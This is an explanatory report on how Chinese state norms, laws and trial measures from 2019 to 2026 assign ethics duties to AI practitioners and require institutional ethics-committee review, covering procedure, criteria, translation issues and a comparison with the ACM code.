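# How China assigns ethical obligations to AI practitioners through state norms and ethics review

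## The documents, who issued them and what force they have

In China, universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies must submit certain artificial intelligence (AI) projects to an internal ethics committee, which can approve a project, send it back for changes or reject it. This system of ethics review grew out of seven documents that state bodies and one state-backed institute issued between 2019 and 2026. The earliest set out principles for anyone who works on AI. The later ones create duties, most of them for employers and some for practitioners, the people who research, design or develop AI. The issuer of a text and the law behind it, if any, are better guides to how binding it is than a title such as "principles", "opinions" or "measures".

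### The Beijing AI Principles

In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, a set of fifteen principles for AI. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the lead drafter. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and the Beijing city government back the Beijing academy, according to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), a report by MERICS, a German think tank on China. The *Principles* give the release date as 25 May, while New America's *Translation* (2019) and the news site TechNode give 28 May. The earlier date is better supported, since *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), published by the news agency Xinhua on 26 May, says the launch was on Saturday the 25th.

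Seven of the fifteen principles concern research and development, three concern use, and five concern governance. Under the first group, AI should benefit society and the environment ("Do Good"), conform to human values, and respect privacy, dignity and freedom ("For Humanity"). Developers should keep improving the reliability and controllability of their systems ("Control Risks") and make them as fair, transparent and traceable as they can ("Be Ethical"). AI should serve as many people as possible, especially those developers tend to neglect ("Be Diverse and Inclusive"), and open platforms should spread its benefits and prevent data monopolies ("Open and Share").

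"Be Responsible" is the only one of the seven principles that names AI researchers and developers. They should both give "sufficient considerations" to the ethical, legal and social impacts and risks that their products may bring, and "take concrete actions to reduce and avoid them". No one is assigned to decide what counts as sufficient, and there is no committee to consult, no form to file and no penalty for researchers who disregard the principle.

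This is close to a voluntary code, like the codes of ethics that professional societies and companies adopt without legal force. The academy proposed its principles "as an initiative". The endorsers were Tsinghua and Peking universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance involving firms such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. TechNode pointed out that the State Council, China's central government, neither wrote nor endorsed the text, though the site thought it very likely that MOST had approved it for publication. If so, the principles had more official approval than the ones Google had published for itself a year before, but the ministry's permission to publish them did not oblige anyone to follow them.

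### Guidance from the ministry's expert committee

In March 2019, MOST set up the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee to research policy recommendations, with Xue Lan of Tsinghua University as chairman. Its seven members included Yi Zeng and people from the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii. On 17 June, about three weeks after the Beijing release, the committee published eight Governance Principles.

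Several of the eight principles cover the same ground as the Beijing text, including fairness, privacy, controllability and research into future risks. "Shared responsibility" is the most relevant to practitioners. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), this principle is that developers, users and other parties should have a strong sense of social responsibility and self-discipline, and should strictly follow laws, ethics and standards. The committee also called for an accountability mechanism to settle who is responsible for what, but did not create one. In 2021, MERICS considered these principles the most official formulation yet of China's approach to AI ethics, but still found a large gap between such principles and the standards, laws and company rules needed to put them into practice.

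The same committee issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the 2021 Norms) on 25 September 2021. They apply to individuals and organisations, and cover the management, development, supply and use of AI. An analyst at MERICS told Xinmei Shen of the *South China Morning Post* that they were the Chinese government's first specification on AI ethics. They are more detailed than the 2019 principles but have no greater force. The translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), comes with a note that the text contains no means of enforcement or punishments.

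The 2021 Norms took effect on publication under Article 25, and guidance from an expert committee needs no enactment, so AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a database entry, is misleading in listing them as a proposal that China has not yet enacted. Article 24 invites government departments, companies, universities and associations to write more specific norms based on these. Chongqing Science and Technology Bureau's *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), a local guide to ethics review, lists the Norms among its bases. The activities it says need review include the management, development, supply and use of AI, the same four headings that the Norms use. So although the Norms alone oblige nobody, a practitioner in Chongqing may meet their content in a review that the employer has to carry out.

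### The Progress Law and the 2022 Opinions

The duty to hold ethics reviews comes from national law. On 24 December 2021 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted a revised *Law of the People's Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021) (the Progress Law), in force since 1 January 2022. Under Article 103, in the English text from China Daily, research institutions, universities, enterprises and public institutions must set up a mechanism for ethics review and review their scientific and technological activities. The Chinese term for such an organisation is *danwei*, or work unit, meaning the university, institute, hospital or company that employs the practitioner and is responsible for ethics review.

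Article 107 is broader and bans research, development and commercialisation that endanger national security, public interests or human health, or that compromise research integrity or scientific ethics. Individuals as well as organisations can face penalties for breaking it. Neither article mentions AI, defines scientific ethics or sets out a review procedure. A company reading the law in January 2022 would have learned that it needed a review mechanism "in accordance with relevant regulations of the state", but not what that mechanism should look like.

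In March 2022, two offices at the top of China's political system, the General Office of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the General Office of the State Council, jointly issued the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics (the 2022 Opinions). Wu (2022) called them the country's first national-level guideline of their kind in the *People's Daily* article *China issues guideline to ensure use of science and technology for good*. The Opinions cover all of science and name life sciences, medicine and AI as fields where work units need ethics committees. Their five principles are human wellbeing, respect for the right to life, fairness, control of risks, and openness.

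The 2022 Opinions, which CSET translated into English as *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), also set expectations for individuals. Scientific and technical staff should learn about ethics on their own initiative, and report and resist conduct that violates ethical requirements. The lead of a research or development project must keep the work within the scope the reviewers approved and manage the ethics of the team.

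The consequences of ignoring the Opinions are less simple than those of breaking a law. The two offices published the Opinions with a notice that every region and government department must implement them, so the orders applied first to officials. Work units are to investigate violations by their own members, and the Opinions list sanctions for the person responsible. Communist Party members also face Party discipline. According to a translator's note in CSET's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, a translation of the 2021 draft, the issuers lowered the authority of the final version by dropping "Guiding" from the title. The issuers nevertheless used the Opinions to set out plans for later rules. They wanted the basic legislation for science to include clear provisions on ethics oversight, and important ethical norms to become laws and regulations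 in good time.

### The trial measures of 2023 and 2026

The Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial), or 2023 Measures, introduced the detailed procedure. MOST issued them with nine other bodies, including other ministries, the national academies and the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission. The notice issuing them, *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (Ministry of Science and Technology, 2023), is dated 7 September 2023. MOST published it on 8 October, and the measures took effect on 1 December. They apply to every field of research. In *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, Gu, You and colleagues (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, described the earlier science ethics documents, including the Progress Law, as broad guidance with few provisions that an organisation could put into practice, and saw the 2023 Measures as the change to workable rules.

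Article 4 of the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, in CSET's English translation (2025), requires a work unit active in a field such as AI to establish an ethics committee if its research touches ethically sensitive areas. Other work units may establish one if they need it. The project lead must apply for the review before starting work. This is the first document in the series to give a specific person in an AI project a definite procedural step.

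The most recent document applies the same system to AI alone. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released a draft in August 2025, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), and issued the final text with nine other bodies in 2026 (the 2026 AI Measures). Sources give different dates because some record the adoption and others the publication. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation, records the adoption on 20 March 2026, the date on the notice. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) dates the publication to 2 April, while Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported the ministry's announcement on 3 April. Under Article 37, the measures came into force on the date of issuance, so companies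 had no grace period after publication.

The text is binding even while it is on trial, though Xinhua's English phrase for it, "trial guideline", may suggest advice. "Trial" (*shixing*) means that the text is provisional and the issuers expect to revise it. The articles repeatedly use "shall", and in the notices of both 2023 and 2026 the issuers instruct recipients to implement the measures.

### Where each document stands in law

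The China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* sets out the formal order of Chinese legislation, with the Constitution at the top, then laws, then the State Council's administrative regulations, and the rules of individual ministries further down. Of the seven documents, only the Progress Law clearly ranks near the top. Principles and norms from an academy or an expert committee have no place in this order, and the 2022 Opinions are policy. The Opinions' authority is political, and it is considerable, since both sets of measures name them as a basis directly after the Progress Law.

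The legal rank of the two sets of measures is less clear. The Library of Congress (2014) warned that a Chinese document with "measures" in its title may be a regulation, a departmental rule (a binding text that a ministry makes within its powers) or only a "normative document", which ministries issue outside the Legislation Law. Article 2 of the current version, China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), still does not list normative documents. MOST keeps the 2023 Measures in the normative documents folder of its website, which suggests that they rank just below departmental rules in the strict sense. The 2026 AI Measures also came out under a numbered notice.

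The distinction matters less than it may seem for a university or a company, because the Progress Law already obliges it to carry out reviews in line with state rules, and the measures supply those rules. The measures also don't need their own penalties, because Article 47 of the 2023 Measures and Article 32 of the 2026 AI Measures direct the authorities to punish violations under existing laws, including the Progress Law.

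| Document | Issuer | Date | Addressees | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 25 May 2019 | Researchers, developers, users and governing bodies | Voluntary |
| Governance Principles | MOST's expert committee | 17 June 2019 | All parties to AI development | Guidance |
| 2021 Norms | The same expert committee | 25 September 2021 | Individuals and organisations that manage, develop, supply or use AI | Guidance, without penalties |
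| Progress Law (revised) | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Adopted 24 December 2021, in force 1 January 2022 | Work units for the review duty; everyone for the ban | National law, with penalties |
| 2022 Opinions | General Offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council | Published 20 March 2022 | Government departments, work units, scientific and technical staff | Party and state policy |
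| 2023 Measures | MOST and nine other bodies | Dated 7 September, in force 1 December 2023 | Work units, project leads and ethics committees in all fields | Binding ministerial text on trial; penalties under other laws |
| 2026 AI Measures | MIIT and nine other bodies | Adopted 20 March, published early April 2026 | The same groups, for AI | As for the 2023 Measures |

### MOST, MIIT and the work unit

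MOST was the lead issuer of the 2023 Measures and has the power to interpret them. MIIT has both roles for the 2026 AI Measures. Seven bodies signed both texts. In 2026 the economic planning commission, the central bank and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, replaced the military committee and two of the academies. The new signatories deal with the economy and online services, which fits a text whose stated purposes include the healthy development of the AI industry.

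MOST still coordinates and guides the supervision of science ethics across the country, while MIIT, with other departments, is responsible for the ethics of AI. Article 29 of the 2026 AI Measures, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates in full, sets out this division. MOST also runs the national platform on which work units register their ethics committees, and handles the day-to-day business of the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, which steers the whole system. The two ministries together draw up the list of higher-risk AI activities that need a second review by outside experts.

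*加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), an official explanation from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, describes the 2023 Measures as the general rules for all fields and the 2026 AI Measures as adapting them to AI in matters such as scope, application papers and the points that reviewers examine. Where the 2026 AI Measures have no provision, the 2023 Measures apply, so an AI company needs both.

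Neither ministry reviews most projects itself. Provincial departments supervise reviews in their territory, and the central ministries in charge of particular industries supervise those in their sector. The work unit carries the primary responsibility. It must give its ethics committee staff, premises and money and let the committee work independently, although it judges projects that the work unit itself wants to pursue.

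## What the 2021 norms ask of people who build AI

The 2021 Norms have 25 articles. Article 3 sets six basic norms for all AI activities: improve human wellbeing, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and improve ethical literacy. Articles 5 to 22 add eighteen specific norms: five for management, four for research and development, four for supply, and five for use.

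The Norms apply directly to individuals ("natural persons" in Article 2), unlike the review duty in the Progress Law. They define research and development as scientific research, technical development and product development, which includes the work of both a doctoral student and a company engineer. Many practitioners also count as suppliers, because supply includes operating an AI service. An engineer who trains a model and then helps to run it should therefore also tell users about its functions and limits (Article 16) and prepare for emergencies (Article 17).

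### The four articles on research and development

Article 10, on self-discipline, asks developers to build ethics into every stage of their work, review that work themselves, and take no part in AI research that violates ethics. In practice, a developer would have to stop when designing a system, when choosing its data and again before release to consider whether the project should go ahead. Nobody else could tell whether the developer had done this, because Article 10 does not require a written record and the Norms define an ethical violation only in the general language of Article 3. An employer could make the duty checkable by requiring a signed assessment at each stage, but that obligation would come from the employer rather than the Norms.

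In Article 10, "self-review" is a better translation of *ziwo shencha* (自我审查) than "self-censorship". The English version that AGORA reproduces has developers "consciously carry out self-censorship", but the rest of the article concerns technical development and self-management, not what developers may say or publish. *Ziwo shencha* is the usual Chinese term for self-censorship, but *shencha* on its own means examination or review. The same translator renders it as "review" in Article 13, which concerns ethics review, and CSET translates it as "examination" in Article 2 and "investigations" in Article 3.

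Under Article 11, developers should strictly follow the relevant laws and standards whenever they collect, store, use, process, transfer, provide or publish data, and should make the data more complete, timely, consistent and accurate. A team assembling a training set would need to record where the data came from, confirm that it is allowed to use them, remove stale records and check the labels. Article 11 is the easiest of the four articles to check. The data laws bind the team whether or not the Norms mention them, and an outsider with access to the data can count missing entries or measure how often two people assign the same label. However, Article 11 sets no minimum, so a team that slightly improves a poor data set can say it has complied.

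Under Article 12, developers should make algorithms more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, make systems more resistant to interference, and "gradually" build AI that others can verify, audit, supervise, trace, predict and trust. They could document how a system produces its outputs, keep logs, and test it on corrupted or hostile inputs. An auditor could inspect all of that if the company granted access, but could not find the company in breach, because the article sets no deadline. The expert committee had also used "gradually" in its 2019 Governance Principles, and in 2021 it added only "verifiable" and "predictable" to the list of goals.

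*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compared those 2019 principles with the requirements of the European Union's expert group on AI, which were also voluntary. The European group requires processes to be transparent, whereas the Chinese committee wants developers to keep improving transparency. Fung and Etienne concluded that the Chinese principles describe an ideal to work towards, while the European ones set conditions that AI must meet from the start. Article 12 fits their description of the Chinese approach well.

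Article 13 deals with bias. Developers should strengthen ethics review when they collect data and develop algorithms, consider the needs of different groups, avoid possible bias, and strive for systems that are inclusive and fair. The obvious step is to compare error rates between groups, for example by sex, age or region, and correct the data or the model where they differ. An outsider could repeat that comparison. But the Norms do not specify which groups matter or how large a gap is acceptable, and different measures of fairness can give different answers about the same system. Article 13 also does not specify who should carry out the ethics review, so a developer in 2021 could have read it as another form of self-review. The 2023 Measures assigned the task to a committee.

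Kaushik (2021), in *AI Ethics*, a commentary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, called the Norms loosely drafted and full of lofty ideals that are easy to prescribe but extremely difficult to implement. The complaint about drafting stems partly from translation. Kaushik quotes the chapter on management as calling for a "rush for quick success", but the Chinese text of Article 5 is an instruction to managers not to rush for it. The complaint about implementation is fair for most of Articles 10 to 13 because careless developers are hard to catch, although conscientious ones can find plenty to do.

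### Responsibility and ethical literacy

Article 3 adds duties that apply to individuals in any role. Humans remain ultimately responsible, so a developer cannot blame the model for a harmful output. People should examine their own conduct at every stage of a system's life, and should not avoid reviews of responsibility or evade the responsibility they have. The duty not to avoid reviews has an effect only if someone holds them, and the Norms, like the 2019 Governance Principles, call for an accountability mechanism without creating one.

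Under the more unusual norm on ethical literacy, practitioners should study AI ethics, help spread knowledge of it, take part in discussions, and neither underestimate nor exaggerate ethical risks. An employer can easily check whether someone attended a course, but it is much harder to judge whether they exaggerated a risk, particularly before it is clear whether the harm will occur. The wording applies equally to a manager who plays down a danger and an engineer who warns of one, although in most companies the manager is better placed to invoke it.

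Article 3 also requires that people be able to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time and to stop the system from running. A developer can meet much of this requirement by building a working stop function, which anyone with access to the system can test.

### Comparison with the ACM code

The best-known Western counterpart is the Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals. *Thinging Ethics for Software Engineers* (2018) dates the current version to 22 June 2018 and lists it alongside a 1999 code for software engineers that the ACM wrote with the IEEE Computer Society.

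The ACM code addresses individuals. It covers all computing professionals, including students and teachers, whether or not they are ACM members, and it has a section for people in leadership roles but none for companies. The 2021 Norms address individuals and organisations together, often in the same sentence, so it can be unclear whether a task belongs to the engineer or the firm.

The ACM code always makes the public good the primary consideration, and Article 3 of the Norms likewise gives priority to the public interest. The two texts differ on rules that conflict with that interest. Under the ACM code, professionals should challenge unethical rules and may break one if they have a compelling ethical justification and accept the consequences. The Norms contain no such exception. Their first basic norm calls for both respect for human rights and compliance with national or regional ethics,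 and Article 11 requires strict adherence to data law.

Article 10 in principle requires developers to turn down some assignments, since they must take no part in unethical research, but it offers no guidance on what to do if the employer insists. The ACM code leaves the final decision on whether to accept an assignment to the professional's ethical judgement. Neither text can protect someone who refuses from losing their job. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) raises a difficulty for both texts: whether a company should develop a tool at all is often a question of business ethics, and individual developers have little influence over it.

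The ACM code and the 2021 Norms differ more sharply on reporting an employer. Under the ACM code, professionals must report signs of risk in a system and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do not act. The code also warns that careless reporting can itself do harm, which is similar to the Chinese norm against exaggerating risks. The 2021 Norms have no article on reporting an employer. The closest is Article 21, in the chapter on use, which says that people who discover security flaws or gaps in regulation while using AI should tell the parties concerned and help solve the problem. China did not instruct scientific staff to report and resist unethical conduct until the 2022 Opinions.

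The ACM can also investigate members for violating its code and, in serious cases, end their membership. The Norms lack even this sanction, though it matters little to most developers, who don't need to belong to the ACM to work.

### Whether reading a code changes decisions

In 2018, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether the ACM code of ethics affects what developers decide. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios that each called for an ethical decision about software. They told some participants to consider the code and compared their answers with those of a control group. The researchers "found no evidence that the ACM code of ethics influences ethical decision-making", as quoted in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

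The 2022 paper cites several works to support the view that guidelines alone do not change professionals' decisions. It also gives reasons why ethics has had little influence on software development, including that some companies disregard professional ethics and that developers lack tools for applying principles to their work.

*Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) tested a tool of that kind in five student software projects, where the design requirements included using a step-by-step method for ethical decisions. The students thought more about ethics and took more responsibility for it, even when they did not personally want to use the method. This suggests that a compulsory procedure can encourage ethical reflection in a way that reading a document does not. But five student projects are limited evidence, and thinking more about ethics does not necessarily lead to a better system.

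The 2018 result would probably hold for a developer who only reads the 2021 Norms, because they are no more specific than the ACM code about what to do in a difficult case and carry no penalty. But the experiment used hypothetical scenarios, in which answers had no consequences, while a real decision may involve a deadline or a manager who wants the product released. With 168 participants, the study could also have missed a small effect. And because it tested the ACM code, applying its result to a Chinese text with official backing is an inference.

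The experiment measured how a text influences the person reading it, so it also leaves out the main way the Norms could matter, which is that an institution can use them to decide what that person has to do. Chongqing's guide to ethics review, for example, applies to individual researchers and research managers as well as to organisations. Article 3 of the 2023 Measures requires everyone carrying out scientific and technological activities to comply with "science and technology ethics norms". It does not name the 2021 Norms, but a reviewer could reasonably include them. A developer whose project needs approval would then have a practical reason to pay attention to bias or transparency, even if reading about them would have made no difference.

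### Guidelines for medical imaging and robots

Subcommittees of the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission have since written guidelines for particular fields, which address practitioners' work much more directly than the 2021 norms do. The Ministry of Science and Technology published an early set on brain–computer interfaces in February 2024 as a reference for research institutions and researchers. Another set covers virtual reality, and two more followed in 2026.

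The ministry released the first of these, *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引* (2026), on 27 August. It concerns AI that analyses medical images such as X-rays and CT scans, and the commission's medical ethics subcommittee wrote it with the 2021 Norms among its references. Much of it turns the general wording of the Norms into research practice:

- **Bias.** Where Article 13 tells developers to avoid bias, researchers in medical imaging should set numerical indicators for it and monitor them from data collection to evaluation.
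- **Reliability.** Researchers should repeat their tests on different equipment, in different hospitals and with different populations.
- **Synthetic data.** Researchers should label artificially generated images and disclose how they made them. They must not use such images to inflate a model's performance or to avoid ethics review.
- **Human control.** A doctor has to make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment.

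An ethics committee could check most of these requirements from a study's records, but some are vague. For example, an algorithm's sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects) should reach a "suitable" standard, with no figure specified.

Section 6 of the medical guidelines sets duties for individuals. Scientific and technical staff should attend ethics training, assess their results objectively, and avoid exaggeration and false publicity. The rule on exaggeration is a narrower version of the 2021 norm against exaggerating risks, and it is easier to apply because a reader can compare a press release with the data behind it. The division of responsibilities is also clearer. In *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*, Liu (2026) reports that Wang Guoyu, a member of the subcommittee, assigns data compliance, algorithm validation and continued monitoring to the developing institution, and expects researchers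 to collect, use and share data lawfully.

The AI ethics subcommittee published the guidelines on intelligent robots on 30 November 2026. In Liu's *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (2026), subcommittee member Gong Ke says robots are treated separately because software can often undo a mistaken decision, but a robot may already have acted on it in the physical world. According to Xinhua's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026), developers should mark robots so that people can recognise them as robots, and let them pause, adjust or stop the robots. Robots that keep learning and adapting need a dedicated supervision mechanism, with set points where a person must confirm a decision. Liu adds that after a major technical update or a change of use, developers should reassess the risks, keep records and, where necessary, return for another review.

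Stricter demands apply to robots that interact emotionally with people or keep them company over a long time. Developers should assess the risk that users become attached or find it hard to leave, and should provide a way to end the relationship. They must not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment. Someone with access to the training objectives and the team's performance targets could check compliance with this last rule, unlike the self-review in Article 10, which no one can check. But the *People's Daily* report *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引* (2026) describes the robot guidelines, like those on brain–computer interfaces, as a reference for institutions and researchers. A developer who ignores them does not break the law just by doing so, but may have to explain the choice to an ethics committee.

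## How a project passes ethics review

### Who needs a committee

Under Article 2 of the 2026 AI Measures, AI research or development needs an ethics review if it may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The rule on which work units need their own ethics committee is separate, and English-language summaries often state it too broadly. Geopolitechs, for example, says in introducing its translation that all universities, research institutions and companies engaged in AI development must establish one. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* and SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* describe the rule in similar terms.

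An AI company needs an ethics committee only if its research touches ethically sensitive areas. This condition comes from Article 4 of the 2023 Measures, to which Article 9 of the 2026 AI Measures refers. Jiang (2023) reported the condition for China Daily in *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*. The 2026 AI Measures also give work units without a committee another way to obtain a review, which would be of little use if every AI company had to have a committee.

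Neither set of measures defines "ethically sensitive", and Gu and colleagues regretted in 2023 that companies still had no clear boundary. They concluded that a company must set up a committee if it works in sensitive areas and has a considerable need for review, while others can decide for themselves or use an outside reviewer. Their reading is better than one that requires every AI company to have a committee, because treating all AI research as sensitive would leave the condition about sensitive areas with no effect on AI companies. A firm whose software finds scratches on machine parts could probably do without a committee, but a firm developing something on the government's list of higher-risk activities could hardly claim that its research was not sensitive.

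The final text makes the duty to establish a committee depend on the research, whereas the August 2025 draft made it depend on the organisation's resources. In CSET's translation, the draft required "work units with the necessary prerequisites" to establish one. A small company with risky projects might therefore not have needed a committee, even though a large company with harmless projects would have.

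A company with no legal duty to set up an ethics committee may still want one. According to *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, a guide to the 2023 Measures by the law firm Zhong Lun, a functioning committee has become a vital criterion for AI companies that want to register their algorithms.

### Members and votes

A committee has at least seven members, including the chair. At least five must attend a meeting, a number SESEC mistakenly gives as the minimum membership. The 2023 Measures require members of different genders and some from outside the work unit, and the 2026 AI Measures require experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Terms last up to five years and are renewable.

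The work unit must set up the committee and register it on the national platform within 30 days. Committee members must attend meetings on time, give independent and impartial opinions, keep what they learn confidential, withdraw when they have a conflict of interest, and take regular training.

A decision needs the support of at least two thirds of the members present. At the smallest permitted meeting, with five members, a project needs four votes, so two members can block it. If all seven attend, it needs five. In the Chinese text of the 2023 Measures, this threshold applies to every review decision, including a rejection, so a vote of three to two neither approves nor rejects the project. Neither set of measures covers that case. Presumably the members would have to agree on changes to the project or meet again.

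### Risk assessment and application

Under Article 9 of the 2023 Measures, scientific and technical staff first assess the ethical risks of their own project, using the committee's method and guidance. If they find that the project falls within the scope of the Measures, the project lead must apply for review. A project that its developers wrongly consider harmless may therefore never reach the committee.

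The project lead's application has three main parts. The first is a project plan, covering its purpose, staff, funding, algorithms, data sources, testing methods, expected products and intended users. The second is an assessment of the ethical risks, with measures for monitoring and preventing them and a plan for emergencies. The third is a written commitment to follow the rules on AI ethics and research integrity.

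The final text requires a narrower risk assessment than the draft did. The draft covered risks from the technology's "intended use, misuse, and abuse", while the final Chinese text mentions only risks from its expected application. For a voice-cloning tool meant for film dubbing, the draft would have required the project lead to consider fraudsters who use it to imitate a victim's relatives. Under the final text, the lead could leave out this risk, although a committee can still ask for more material.

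The committee then decides whether to accept the application. If documents are missing, it must list all of them at once. There is no deadline for acceptance, and the 30 days for a decision start only when the committee has accepted the application.

On acceptance the committee also chooses one of three procedures, according to the likelihood and severity of the risks and the urgency of the work:

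- The general procedure is a meeting, in person or online, of at least five members with different kinds of expertise. They can invite outside advisers, who have no vote.
- The simplified procedure needs only two members, whom the chair selects. It is for projects no riskier than daily life, small changes to an approved plan that do not worsen the balance of risk and benefit, and routine follow-up. If the two members disagree, have doubts or reach a negative opinion, the project goes to a full meeting.
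- The emergency procedure, for events such as a public health crisis, should normally take no more than 72 hours. Article 39 of the 2023 Measures forbids anyone to use an emergency as a reason to avoid review or lower its standards.

### The six criteria

Article 15 of the 2026 AI Measures sets out what reviewers should concentrate on:

- Human wellbeing: whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
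- Fairness: whether the choice of training data and the design of the system are reasonable, and whether the team has taken steps against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation". Geopolitechs connects this last term with the treatment of workers on ride-hailing and food delivery platforms.
- Controllability and trustworthiness: whether the system can cope with extreme conditions and interference, whether users can control it and intervene, and whether the team has plans for monitoring and emergencies.
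- Transparency and explainability: whether the team discloses the system's purpose, logic and potential risks to a reasonable extent, and uses effective technical means to make it easier to explain.
- Accountability and traceability: whether logs record enough about the data, algorithms and models at each stage, and whether the staff are qualified.
- Privacy: whether the team protects private data sufficiently when it collects, stores, processes and uses them.

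The draft had five criteria, with no separate item on privacy. It put social value and human wellbeing at the end, together with staff qualifications. The final text moves wellbeing to the top and adds privacy to both the criteria and the general principles. It also drops respect for intellectual property from the general principles.

Most of these subjects also appear in the 2021 Norms, but here a committee, rather than the developer, judges whether the work is good enough. The criteria contain no thresholds, so each committee must decide what counts as "reasonable" or "sufficient", and two committees could reach different conclusions about the same system. Article 18 allows partners in a joint project to recognise each other's reviews, so they might prefer the more lenient committee. But under the 2023 Measures, projects with foreign partners must pass the reviews that each partner's country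 prescribes.

### Decision, appeal and follow-up

The committee must decide within 30 calendar days of accepting an application. It can extend this period if the case is complex or material is missing, but it must specify the extension.

Under Article 16 of the 2026 AI Measures, the ethics committee can approve a project, require changes and then review it again, or reject it. The Chinese text calls the second option *xiugai hou zaishen* (修改后再审), and MIIT's official explanation uses the same words. CSET correctly translated this in the draft as "review again after revision", but Geopolitechs translates it as "approval after modification". A project lead who relied on the Geopolitechs version might make the changes and start work without the required second review.

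Under the 2023 Measures, a committee can approve a project, approve it after changes, require a new review after changes, or reject it. The 2026 text leaves approval after changes off its list, but the list ends with *deng* (等), or "and so on", so a committee could argue that this option is still available.

An applicant who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal, and if the grounds are sufficient, the committee must decide again within seven working days. The 2023 Measures set no deadline for either step. The appeal goes to the same committee, and neither text provides for an appeal to an outside body.

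After approval, the project lead must watch for changes in the ethical risks and report them promptly. The committee must carry out follow-up reviews, generally at least every 12 months. It checks whether the team has kept to the plan, whether the safeguards are in place and whether the risks have changed, and it can suspend or end the project.

### Service centres

Under the 2023 Measures, a work unit that had no ethics committee, or whose committee lacked the expertise for a particular project, had to commission another organisation's committee in writing. Under the 2026 AI Measures, it commissions a service centre instead. Provincial authorities or central ministries can set up these centres within existing organisations, and must supervise them. A centre needs full-time staff who can review AI projects, and it follows the same criteria and time limits as a committee. The project lead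 still has to submit the application.

People without an employer, such as independent developers, must commission a centre themselves if their project falls within the scope of the measures. The 2023 Measures already covered this group, but CSET's translation of Article 13 obscures this by referring to a work unit that "has no personnel to carry out S&T activities", where the Chinese phrase means people who have no work unit. *《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的解读与实施思考* (Zhou, Sun and Zhou, 2024) also lists review for people without a work unit among the new features of the 2023 text.

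Service centres can also carry out expert reconsideration on behalf of the authorities. Article 11 of the final text forbids a centre from both reviewing and reconsidering the same project, which the draft would have allowed.

### Expert reconsideration

Projects on a published list need a second review after the committee or service centre has given its preliminary approval. The list in the 2023 Measures has seven items, including research on human embryos and brain implants. The list for AI has three, which repeat the last three items of the 2023 list:

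1. Systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.
2. Models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness.
3. Highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

CSET's translation of the second item uses "or" in "mobilize public opinion or channel social awareness", but the Chinese uses *he* (和), which means "and". On a strict reading, a system must have both capabilities to be on the list. The text defines neither, and a system that can do one can often do the other, so few projects are likely to fall outside the list for this reason.

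The committee judges whether a project is on the list of those that require reconsideration. If it is, the work unit, not the project lead, must apply. State-owned enterprises under the central government, and universities, institutes and hospitals directly under central bodies, apply to the relevant ministry. All other work units apply to the responsible provincial department.

The ministry or department then appoints a panel of at least five experts. CSET's English version seems to require five specialists in the technology plus experts in ethics and law, but the Chinese text sets five as the minimum for the whole panel. Members of the committee that first reviewed the project cannot take part. The panel examines whether the committee's preliminary opinion complies with the rules and is reasonable. Under the 2023 Measures, a reasonable opinion takes account of China's technological development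 as well as the project's risks.

The panel can approve a project only if two thirds of all its experts vote in favour, so a panel of five needs four votes. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against, whereas the committee counts only the members present. The panel has 30 days to respond. The committee or service centre then bases its final decision on the panel's opinion, so it would be very hard to approve a project that the panel had turned down.

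### Example: a public chatbot

Suppose a private company wants to develop a chatbot that answers the public's questions about news and government policy. The project could affect public order, so it needs an ethics review. The company has a seven-member ethics committee.

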